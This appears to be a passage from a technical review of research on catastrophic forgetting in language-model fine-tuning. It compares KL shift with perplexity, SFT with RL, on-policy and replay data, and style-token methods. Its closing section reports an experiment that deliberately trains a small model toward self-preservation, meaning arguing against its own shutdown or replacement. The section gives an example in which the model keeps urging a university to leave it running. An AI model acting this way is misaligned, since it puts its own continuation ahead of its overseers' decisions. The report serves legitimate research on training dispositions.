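Neither the perplexity of the training text nor the removal of its improbable tokens reliably predicts forgetting, partly because forgetting also depends heavily on the learning rate and the amount of training. Model shift reflects the effects of both. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that one measure of this shift, KL(student‖trained model) on prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model has forgotten. Computing it requires no data from older tasks, which is convenient because a general-purpose model has too many abilities to list.

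Their main experiments compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. The student learned to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. For SFT, they used maths solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o, keeping only the correct ones. For RL, they rewarded the student's own answers when they were correct, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and average score on six general tests.

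As accuracy on the new task rose, the general scores stayed nearly constant with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in maths. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference in its older skill of opening and closing drawers. SFT on the chemistry questions produced a similar trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't prevent the problem.

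A single quadratic curve relating KL(student‖trained) to forgetting accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Choosing labels that keep the shift small

Such a correlation could arise even if KL doesn't cause forgetting, because longer or more aggressive training increases both the shift and the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a toy problem in which they could change the shift by changing the labels. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, using 500 images for each task. In the parity task, any even digit is a correct label for any even number. They then trained the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

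Five labels are correct for each digit, so SFT can teach the task in different ways. One training set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another drew its labels from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd ones. An "oracle" set used the student's probabilities for the correct labels, rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose the student gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20%. If SFT raises the probability of 0 to 96% and leaves 1% for each of the others, KL(student‖trained) is 2.1 nats. If SFT instead gives 0 and 4 a probability of 48.5% each, and again leaves 1% for each of the others, the KL is 1.4 nats. Training on the oracle labels leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the KL is zero.

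Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved during training, and the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. The two arbitrary label sets gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same curve of forgetting against KL. With the oracle labels, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. A network trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched that network on both tasks, within noise. The outputs the network learned therefore mattered more than whether it learned them by SFT or RL.

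This is better evidence of a cause than the language-model correlation, because the researchers intervened on the labels. But changing the labels also changes the gradients, the weights and the internal representations, so the experiment doesn't isolate KL. They compared KL with several of these alternatives:

| Change between student and trained network | R² for forgetting in the toy problem |
|---|---|
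| KL(student‖trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖student) | 0.93 |
| Total variation, half the summed absolute differences in probability | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weights, by spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, by summed absolute change | 0.34 |
| Internal activations, by Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
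| Internal activations, by summed absolute change | 0.52 |

The direction of the KL made little difference to how well it explained forgetting, while measures of the weights and activations explained it much less well. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea that RL forgets less because it changes only a few weights. They found that RL appeared to change few weights because a low-precision number format had rounded small updates to zero. With a more precise format, the pattern disappeared and the models performed identically.

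The table covers only the toy network, so it can't show that KL would explain forgetting better than the alternatives in a language model. The researchers also compared their trained language models' representations of Wikipedia paragraphs with the student's. The similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, at similar accuracy on the new task. Representation similarity therefore also distinguished the method that caused forgetting from the one that didn't.

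### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

RL starts from answers the student already gives. Let Z be the probability that the student answers a prompt correctly, and let q be any source that writes only correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues use the identity

KL(q‖student) = −log Z + KL(q‖the student's correct answers)

If the student is correct 20% of the time, any source that gives only correct answers is at least 1.61 nats away from it. A source that gives those answers in the same proportions as the student is exactly 1.61 nats away, and any other is farther. An RL update with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure pushes the student towards this nearest source, which changes as the student does. SFT on another writer's answers pulls the student towards that writer's mix of answers, however far away it is.

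Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, this process ends at the correct solution with the smallest KL(trained‖student). They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the conditions. The theorem also uses the opposite direction of KL from their forgetting law.

The law's own direction has a similar split, which appears in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a later theoretical treatment. If training raises the success rate from z to α,

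KL(student‖trained) = z log(z/α) + (1 − z) log[(1 − z)/(1 − α)] + z·C + (1 − z)·W

where C is the KL between the two models' correct answers and W is the KL between their wrong ones. Raising success from 20% to 90% costs 1.36 nats whatever the training method. Suppose the student uses two correct methods equally often and the trained model uses one of them 99% of the time. C is then 1.61, which adds 0.32 nats. *Denser ≠ Better* concludes that a teacher who alters the mix of answers causes extra forgetting, but it assumes the link between KL and forgetting instead of testing it.

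RL also makes wrong answers less likely, while SFT only makes correct ones more likely, and this difference could explain the result. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one group of models on-policy with correct answers only, and another on fixed text that included wrong answers to avoid. The on-policy models learned and forgot much like models trained with full RL, while the others resembled models trained with SFT. This suggests that on-policy sampling mattered more than training against wrong answers.

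### When a student's own answers are not enough

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with Llama and Qwen models. They trained models on one of three tasks, which were following instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They measured forgetting as the average drop in score across the other two tasks, a maths test and two safety tests. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a 70B Llama model's correct MMLU answers raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the other tests by an average of 38.5 points. RL raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points with no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm learned less, but in most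 cases they also forgot little.

They explain the result through the two directions of KL. SFT pushes a model to cover the whole target distribution, whereas RL with a KL penalty reduces KL(trained‖target), which lets the model settle on one peak, or mode, and ignore the rest. By this account, a model trained with RL should forget more, because nothing stops it from abandoning an old peak.

A simulation resolved the puzzle, using a target with an old peak, representing prior knowledge, and a new one, representing the task. When the model had only one peak, RL did forget slightly more than SFT. When the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under RL and 0.64 under SFT. When the model had two peaks, RL moved one onto the target's new peak and left the one on the old peak almost intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap with the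 old peak. RL also began to forget when the new peak was further away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in a two-peak model whose peaks are already in the right places, SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old peak to zero.

But these models have no prompts, so they describe only how new answers can displace old ones to the same question, whereas learning Countdown harms safety only through weights that the two tasks share. The argument about peaks also relies on the KL penalty to define the target, and RL usually forgot just as little without that penalty. The experiments are stronger evidence for the value of on-policy data than for this explanation.

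Chen and colleagues also trained students on their own correct outputs, collected before training. For the smaller models, they report the average performance loss on other tasks and KL(student‖trained). Each cell gives the loss in percentage points, then the KL. Judging by its size, the KL appears to be summed over whole responses.

| Student and new task | SFT on self-outputs | SFT on the 70B model's answers | RL |
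|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

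Training on self-outputs often shifted the model nearly as far as training on another model's text, even though, by the identity above, no all-correct data can be closer to the student. This seems hard to reconcile with the toy problem, where sampling from the student and keeping the correct answers gives exactly the oracle labels. It also differs from the results of Wu and colleagues, whose students forgot very little after training on self-outputs.

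The learning rate probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues trained these two students at a fairly high rate. Using a tenth of that rate reduced forgetting but gave lower accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data. The fixed file may also matter, because it held at most five answers per prompt, a much narrower range than the student could have written, and it stayed the same while the model changed.

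Refreshing the training data removed most of the forgetting. At the start of each epoch, or pass over the prompts, Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the current model and kept the correct ones. Qwen models trained this way on IFEval and MMLU matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run worked nearly as well as RL itself. The data can therefore come from somewhat earlier versions of the model, which is useful because generating new answers at every update takes a lot of compute.

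### Why perplexity beforehand can give a different ranking

A small shift may only mean that the learning rate was low or that training stopped early. Even if two students learn their datasets perfectly, ranking them by shift can reverse their ranking by data distance. This is because data distance averages over the source's responses, while the shift in the forgetting law averages over the student's. After perfect learning, that shift equals KL(student‖source).

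Suppose a student answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. One dataset makes C more common, and the other nearly eliminates B:

| Dataset | Perplexity before training | KL(source‖student) before | KL(student‖trained) after perfect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 40%, C 20% | 6.9 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| A 99%, B 0.9%, C 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.64 | 1.66 |

The second dataset has lower perplexity than the first because the first contains an answer the student rarely gives. But the shift measured after training is more than seven times as large for the second dataset, because it removes an answer the student often gives. A developer who wants to teach something new without narrowing the student's behaviour might well prefer the first.

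### Does the relation hold in other experiments?

In all six rows of Chen and colleagues' table, RL had the smallest KL and the least forgetting. But in four of the six, the SFT method with the larger KL forgot less, although some of those differences are small enough to be noise. The correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52 across the whole table and falls to about 0.37 without the six RL results. KL seems to distinguish RL from SFT better than it distinguishes one SFT run from another.

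KL values aren't comparable across tasks either. Qwen lost 14.0 points on other tasks after training on MMLU with a KL of 3.0, whereas Llama lost nothing after RL on Countdown with a KL of 70.6. If these values are summed over each response, longer responses would raise them without necessarily causing more forgetting. Averaging per token would help, but it doesn't settle whether KL explains forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured per-token KL on the training data for student models learning new facts. On one dataset, a larger KL went with more forgetting, and on another the relation was often the reverse. Each correlation was computed from only six models, so only correlations stronger than about 0.8 could be distinguished from chance.

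*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on school maths and compared mild SFT with a deliberately harsh "stress" run of five epochs at a high learning rate. Nie also tried RL and on-policy distillation, in which an SFT-trained teacher continued text that the student had begun. The last column shows how far the models' outputs drifted.

| Training | Maths (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Drift × 1,000 |
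|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% | 9.6 |
| Stress SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% | 10.9 |
| Distillation from mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% | 14.7 |
| Distillation from stress SFT | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% | 10.9 |
| RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% | 11.0 |

Mild SFT improved the student's maths with almost no loss of other abilities, so training on fixed data doesn't always cause forgetting. A student distilled only from the stress-trained teacher still beat that teacher on every test. Stress SFT, distillation from the stress-trained teacher and RL produced nearly equal drift but very different amounts of forgetting. Nie measured drift by comparing the words in the outputs, not with KL, and two models can use similar words while giving very different probabilities to the right answer. The experiment challenges the idea that every measure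 of output distance explains forgetting, but it doesn't test the KL law.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) questions how much forgetting SFT causes. It revisits experiments by both Shenfeld's and Chen's groups, and reports that changing only the learning rate and batch size gives SFT similar gains with better retention. On a science task with Qwen2.5-7B, SFT settings with similar gains could differ substantially in retention. Even when settings were selected only for gains on the new task, the reported extent of forgetting was hard to reproduce. This weakens the claim that RL is inherently safer than SFT. The KL law could still hold if the better-tuned models also diverged less from the original model.

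### Shift on the new task or on old ones?

A model forgets an older task when its answers to that task's prompts get worse. KL on new prompts cannot by itself cause forgetting, so it can only indicate what happens on the older prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues chose KL on new prompts because developers can measure it, and they say they don't know why a larger shift there disrupts old knowledge. In their toy problem, updates with larger shifts on the digits tended to point in directions that harmed the clothing task.

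KL divergence measured on the new task can fail to indicate forgetting when training affects the model differently on prompts from new and earlier tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on a series of reasoning tasks, and found that the models forgot earlier tasks under standard RL. They point out that the usual KL penalty applies only to data from the current task. Penalising KL on earlier tasks instead reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tested, without storing old training examples.

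*TMS* (2026) proves that, for any test with scores between 0 and 1, the average score changes by at most the average of √(2·KL(trained‖student)) over the test's prompts. If the KL averages 0.02 nats per response, the average score can change by at most 0.2. At 0.5 nats the limit is 1, the full range of scores, so it no longer rules out any change. The standard inequality behind the theorem gives a limit half as large, which becomes useless at 2 nats. The theorem therefore shows that a tiny shift on old prompts does little harm, but not that a large shift does much.

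In 2024, Kalajdzievski had already defined forgetting as shift on old text, measured with the surprisal score described earlier. A benchmark score can miss such a shift. In one experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on 6,400 instruction examples. Its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as before on just 67.2% of them, because gains on some questions largely offset losses on others. Under Kalajdzievski's definition, improvements and harmless changes therefore also count as forgetting.

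Kalajdzievski found that the shift on Wikipedia text rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, with R² values of 0.945 for instructions and 0.974 for news articles. Kalajdzievski concluded that stopping early or training fewer parameters couldn't avoid forgetting. But all the models received the same kind of training for at most 260 updates, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other.

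Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, intervened on the shift directly. They sampled text from the student before training, without giving it a question, and added this "replay" text to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replay text

Replay mixes text sampled from the student, the model before fine-tuning, into the training data. The expected next-token loss on this text equals KL(student‖trained) plus the student's entropy. Because that entropy is constant, training on the text reduces the KL divergence, so replay works as an estimate of a KL penalty. At the start, the trained model is still identical to the student, so the replay updates cancel out on average. For the same reason, a model learns nothing on average from its own outputs unless they are selected. Once fine-tuning moves the model away from the student,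 the replay updates pull it back.

In one experiment, Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then on maths. Replay prevented most of the forgetting, and an exact KL penalty at each token did slightly better than next-token training because its gradients were less noisy. They then taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three knowledge tests, whether the replay text came from Llama itself or from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. Next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because Llama had to learn another unfamiliar distribution.

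These experiments are the best support for the KL explanation, but the KL is computed on text resembling the student's earlier training data, not on prompts from the new task. They also show that limiting the shift can limit how well a model learns the new task. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English, while one of the same size trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Marek and colleagues think the second model had too little spare capacity. Most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer, so it's uncertain how often this limit affects larger ones.

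Even on old prompts, KL measures only a model's outputs, not the abilities that remain inside it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then on text generated without some of its rules. The models stopped producing the missing patterns long before their internal representations of those patterns decayed. A large KL can therefore mean that training has suppressed an ability that remains largely intact.

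## Is the harm done by improbable tokens or by an unfamiliar way of reasoning?

Training a model on text far from its own output distribution can damage abilities unrelated to that text, and researchers have two main explanations. One is that improbable tokens produce large updates, which disturb whatever else depends on the same weights. The other is that the model picks up the writer's way of reasoning and reasons badly in it. The damaged ability may be gone if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, the model probably still has the ability and has only stopped working in the way that brought it out.

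### How an improbable token could affect another task

Before computing probabilities, a language model gives every token a score called a logit. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The SFT loss on a target token is its surprisal. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper on making models unlearn data, gives the slope of this loss with respect to each logit:

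slope at the target token = p(target) − 1

slope at any other token k = p(k)

Training moves each logit opposite to its slope, so the target's logit gets the upward force of 1 − p mentioned earlier in the discussion of masking. This force is 0.1 when the target's probability is 0.9, and 0.99 when it is 0.01.

The force can't exceed 1, whereas surprisal has no upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.0001 has twice the surprisal of one with a probability of 0.01, but the force is only 1% larger. Extremely improbable tokens therefore raise a dataset's perplexity much more than they raise the force on the student.

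To damage another task, the force has to reach it through shared weights. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a simple model of how this happens with facts. When a student learns a new fact, the score of any answer to an old question changes by

change = learning rate × answer term × overlap

The answer term grows with the force on the new answer and depends on how the old and new answers are related. The overlap is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two subjects. If the student learns that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece, the update also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly.

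Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B that invented places were in randomly chosen real countries. Some places had names like Bergadena, made of pieces of real place names. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee, and two intermediate sets had names with one or two pieces replaced by parts of identifiers. None of the names indicated the right country, so the answers were presumably about equally improbable. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost on previously learned facts after learning 10,000 new ones.

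| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on known facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the loss was 38 points when the new subjects had realistic names and 4 points when they had identifiers instead. Kaplan and colleagues also replaced the countries in the answers with random identifiers, which must have been far less probable than "Greece". The loss rose only to 41 points for the subjects with realistic names and stayed at 4 for the others. In this experiment, how improbable the answers were mattered much less than how closely the new subjects resembled the old ones.

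### Limiting the outputs or limiting the weights

If the damage came only from the size of the updates, keeping the weights close to their earlier values should prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this while training the student on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. One penalised the squared distance between the student's weights and those of a snapshot from early in training. Another penalised KL(snapshot‖trained model) on the training text, which they call "self-distillation" although the student doesn't write any of the text. They scaled the weight penalty so that its gradients were the same size as the KL penalty's.

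| Training method | Known facts, not used in training | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| KL penalty | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Accuracy on the known facts had peaked at about 93%, so the KL penalty prevented most of the loss and the weight penalty very little. When the experiment used invented places, a stronger weight penalty reduced forgetting only by making it harder for the student to learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a weight penalty restrains all changes equally, while a KL penalty restrains the changes that alter answers. Applying the KL penalty to only the snapshot's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but using 76 random tokens didn't help.

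This is evidence against the idea that large changes in the weights are harmful in themselves. Weight penalties can still be useful, since elastic weight consolidation preserved general abilities well in the translation experiments by Scholz and colleagues. They estimated the important weights from a sample of general instructions, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used questions from the training set that the student could already answer. Matching the two penalties' gradients also doesn't guarantee that the weights moved equally far.

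### Students that take on another model's voice

Prasanna and colleagues argued in May 2026 that the harm comes from an unfamiliar reasoning style. They published their work as a forum post, which was not peer-reviewed and gives most of its results as charts. They used LoRA to train student models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests. They then tested each student on 200 problems each from IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and a set of Olympiad problems.

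The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems. The size of the loss varied widely across students and teachers. MMLU requires only one token per answer, whereas MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems usually require long written reasoning. Within MATH-500, the losses were larger on harder problems. Kaplan and colleagues also trained a student on Alpaca, and its accuracy on short factual questions fell only from 82.0% to 79.5%, which is within the noise for 229 questions. Both results suggest that chat training affects extended reasoning more than brief recall.

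Prasanna and colleagues considered whether the students got worse by imitating weak teachers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. They also tested whether fine-tuning had in effect added noise to the weights. They trained students on a mixture of two kinds of text, each with its own label in the system prompt, so that the student could associate the teacher's style with only one label. The students did worse under the teacher's label but as well as before under the other, whereas general noise would have affected both. But the mixture also gave the students practice in their ordinary style, so the experiment doesn't show that the damage would be limited in this way without such practice.

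Perplexity did not explain the damage well either. The perplexity of a teacher's answers under the student correlated only weakly with how much ability the student lost. Prasanna and colleagues also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher. The lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less damage.

They concluded that the students had adopted a reasoning style they used poorly. They define a reasoning style as a model's habitual phrases, order of steps, checks and notation. Qwen models, for example, usually set out their maths with headings and formatted equations, but stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8B Llama model.

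Prasanna and colleagues regard the students' easy recovery as their strongest evidence. They trained a student on a few chat answers it had written before the damaging training. These answers had nothing to do with the benchmarks and could hardly have taught the student advanced maths again, but they usually restored most of its performance.

Other tests supported the same conclusion. When Prasanna and colleagues began a damaged Qwen student's solutions with text from the original Qwen model, the student's performance recovered quickly. The same openings helped Llama models less, so the benefit did not come simply from revealing part of the solution. Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering, lost less performance when the training covered only final answers and the test allowed them to reason first.

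Students trained on the pirate answers lost little or nothing, except on IFEval, where some instructions concern style. This is a problem for the simplest versions of both the large-update explanation and the style explanation, because pirate wording is improbable under a normal prompt and is also an unfamiliar style. The result makes sense if the harm comes from changing the order of steps and the checks, since a student can adopt pirate wording without changing either.

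Prasanna and colleagues hold their conclusion tentatively, and describe their pieces of evidence as individually weak but convincing together. They report several results that fit less neatly:

- Reinforcement learning did not restore performance consistently.
- When a damaged student had up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem, the gap to the original narrowed but didn't close.
- After fine-tuning of all its weights, a 70B Llama student recovered only partly when they trained it on its own earlier text.

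With 200 problems per benchmark, a score also has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so small losses and recoveries could be due to chance.

### What a weak correlation with perplexity can and can't rule out

The number lists mainly show that average surprisal is a poor measure of an update, so they are weaker evidence against the large-update explanation than they look. Suppose the student gives each of 1,000 numbers a probability of 0.001, and the teacher also chooses among them evenly. When a number appears, training pushes it up by 0.999. Each of the 999 examples with other numbers pushes it down by 0.001, so over 1,000 examples the pushes cancel.

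Now suppose the student begins its answers with "Okay" 95% of the time and "We" 2% of the time, while the teacher always begins with "We". Every example pushes "We" up by 0.98 and "Okay" down by 0.95, and nothing pushes back. The opening word has a perplexity of 50 and the number has a perplexity of 1,000, yet only the opening changes the student. Averaged over the source's text, the push on token k is

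average push on k = source(k) − student(k)

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* derives the size of the first update in a simplified model and finds that it is this same difference. The number lists are therefore evidence against perplexity as a predictor, but they do not show whether damage comes from tokens on which the source and student consistently disagree.

Style may be where the two disagree most consistently. An opening phrase or a connective can recur in thousands of answers on different subjects, so the updates it causes add up, whereas an unusual fact may appear once. Such phrases also occur throughout the student's own solutions to maths problems, which probably gives them the kind of overlap that spread the damage in the experiments with invented towns. A list of numbers has much less in common with a maths solution. On this view, many consistent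 updates can produce a change of reasoning style, among other effects. No experiment described here tests this directly.

The existing remedies don't separate the two explanations. Selective token masking removes improbable tokens, but many of these may be stylistic. The confident conflicts that Diao and colleagues blame for forgetting can also be differences of wording, as in their example of a student that would write "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron".

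Another test by Prasanna and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They put examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for evaluation, so that the student could match the teacher's style without adopting it by default. This prevented much of the damage in two students and helped less in two others. But the examples should also make the teacher's wording more probable, and so make each update smaller.

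### Letting the student write the connecting words

A more direct test is to keep the teacher's content and change only the style. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, do this with a method called TESSY. It divides a solution into capability tokens, such as code and numbers, and style tokens, such as "wait" and "but". The teacher writes the capability tokens and the student writes the style tokens:

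1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, usually starting with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see".
2. A small classifier finds where the style tokens end, and the program deletes everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues from there, and a second classifier cuts its text where the capability tokens end.
4. The two models alternate until the reasoning is complete, and the student then writes the final answer.

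In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on solutions to 80,000 programming questions. The student had already had extensive training in reasoning, and the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows the student's average score on four programming tests and its average score on four maths and science tests.

| Training text | Programming | Maths and science |
|---|---|---|
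| None | 37.2% | 69.0% |
| The teacher's solutions | 27.2% | 66.7% |
| The student's solutions, written with the teacher's in view | 32.1% | 65.7% |
| The student's best solution out of five | 36.7% | 68.1% |
| TESSY | 45.1% | 69.9% |

The teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens in the TESSY data. Having the student write the rest turned a 10.0-point loss in programming into a 7.9-point gain. TESSY's advantage over the teacher's unmodified text was about 17 points when the teacher was GPT-OSS, but only 1.1 points when it was another Qwen model.

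This is good evidence that style tokens matter, but it doesn't show why. The student's connecting words are both more familiar to it and more probable under its distribution than the teacher's, so both explanations predict an improvement. Huang and colleagues don't compare the tokens' probabilities. They also mention evidence that words such as "wait" help models reason. If they do, TESSY changes part of the reasoning as well as its style.

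Shorter solutions may explain some of the gain. The student's connecting words appear to have led the teacher to finish sooner. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the combined solutions scored 11 points higher than GPT-OSS alone on one programming test, but with 64,000 tokens GPT-OSS alone scored slightly higher. The trained students also had a limit of 40,000 tokens, so a student that had learned to reason at GPT-OSS's length may have run out of tokens more often, whatever its style.

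*Learning to Learn from Context* also found that students reasoned for about as long as their teachers. Kimi-K3's student learned to reason as briefly as its teacher, but it did no better than other students with similar reasoning lengths because it hadn't learned the skill that made short reasoning work for Kimi-K3.

The student still got worse when it was fine-tuned on solutions it had written entirely itself with the teacher's solution in view. It lost 5.1 points in programming and 3.3 in maths and science, even though the wording of these rephrased solutions should have been familiar. Huang and colleagues suggest that rewriting can introduce shortcuts. A student that already has the answer has less need to try an approach, check it and give it up. If so, the text can sound like the student but omit part of its usual reasoning process, and perplexity might not reveal the difference.

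Even text with perfect content can do harm at first. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on human solutions to the GSM8K test and tested it on the same problems. After one full pass over the solutions, its score fell well below its starting point, although it later rose as the model memorised them. The paper suggests that the model first learned superficial features, since the human solutions are very short. A model that copies their brevity has fewer steps to work out an answer. The form of a text can also help. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning.

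If the harm comes from giving up a practised way of reasoning, a model without one should be harmed less. Huang and colleagues found that training on the teacher's solutions improved the base version of Qwen3-8B, although it remained well behind the reasoning version. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in a Qwen student after both trained on solutions from a larger Qwen model, and attributes the difference to how well student and teacher match. But the Qwen student was a base model and the Gemma student was instruction-tuned, so their earlier training could also explain the difference.

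### Suppressed first, damaged later

The two explanations conflict most over whether the ability survives, and the answer may depend on how long the training lasts. The models in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* stopped writing certain patterns long before their internal representations of those patterns decayed. Until the representations decayed, the models could still use the patterns when a prompt contained them. A model that had learned two languages went through the same sequence of changes after fine-tuning on one of them.

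The time until the model stops using a pattern is proportional to 1 / (learning rate), while the time until its internal representation of the pattern decays is proportional to 1 / (learning rate)². Halving the rate therefore doubles the first period and quadruples the second. A developer could train for twice as long at half the rate and get the same change in behaviour, with only half as much progress towards losing the representation. This may partly explain why Lin and colleagues found less damage at low learning rates, though a lower rate can also mean that the student adopts less of the teacher's style.

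The rapid recoveries in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments look like the early stage, in which the student has changed its habits but kept most of its ability. Training that changed all the weights of the 70B Llama student may have done deeper damage, since that student recovered only partly. The factual losses are harder to classify. The internal representations of known places shifted by about 5% in every run, and by about 11% when the student learned realistic names without a KL penalty, but Kaplan and colleagues allow that the student may still have the facts and fail to recall them.

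A cleaner test would edit the same correct solutions in two ways. One version would change the connectives and the order of steps, and the other would change details of the content, with both producing the same average push on the student. If the size of the push causes the harm, both versions should do similar damage. If style causes it, the first version should do more damage, and a little of the student's own earlier text should undo it. Average perplexity can't separate style from content because it combines them in one number, though rewrites that keep the content fixed come closer.

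## Do familiar demonstrations instil a stronger and more general disposition?

A developer who teaches a disposition wants to change the student's habits, so text that changes the student very little may be a poor choice. De la Fuente and Conmy came closest to a controlled test of this by having two models rewrite the same demonstrations.

### The same responses with two rewriters

The researchers targeted two dispositions, concern for animals and self-preservation, in which the model argues to keep running when someone proposes to shut it down or replace it. GPT-4.1 wrote a first response to each prompt. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote that response to make the reasons behind the disposition more explicit. The researchers trained the student on each set of rewrites for five passes and repeated every run with three random seeds.

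GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled both dispositions more strongly than the student's own rewrites, but the student's own preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The pattern held when the student wrote the first responses too, although who wrote them also affected how strong the dispositions were. The accuracy advantage may be narrow, because MMLU scores did not clearly differ between the two kinds of rewrite and MATH scores fell more uniformly.

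The self-preservation test also measures generalisation. The training data consisted of single questions and answers, whereas in the test an auditor model talked to the student model for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the student model worked on a university help desk during an account migration. When the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, the model kept recommending that the university leave the model running, and the judge scored the transcript 8.

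Two more models, Qwen3.6-27B and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, then rewrote the same first responses. Without any of this training, the student scored about 73% to 74% on GPQA.

| Rewriter | GPQA after animal-welfare training | GPQA after self-preservation training |
|---|---|---|
| The student, Qwen3.5-4B | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 | 57.1% to 60.4% across both | 57.1% to 60.4% across both |

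The losses followed the average surprisal of the rewrites under the student, so data distance predicted the damage to GPQA well here.

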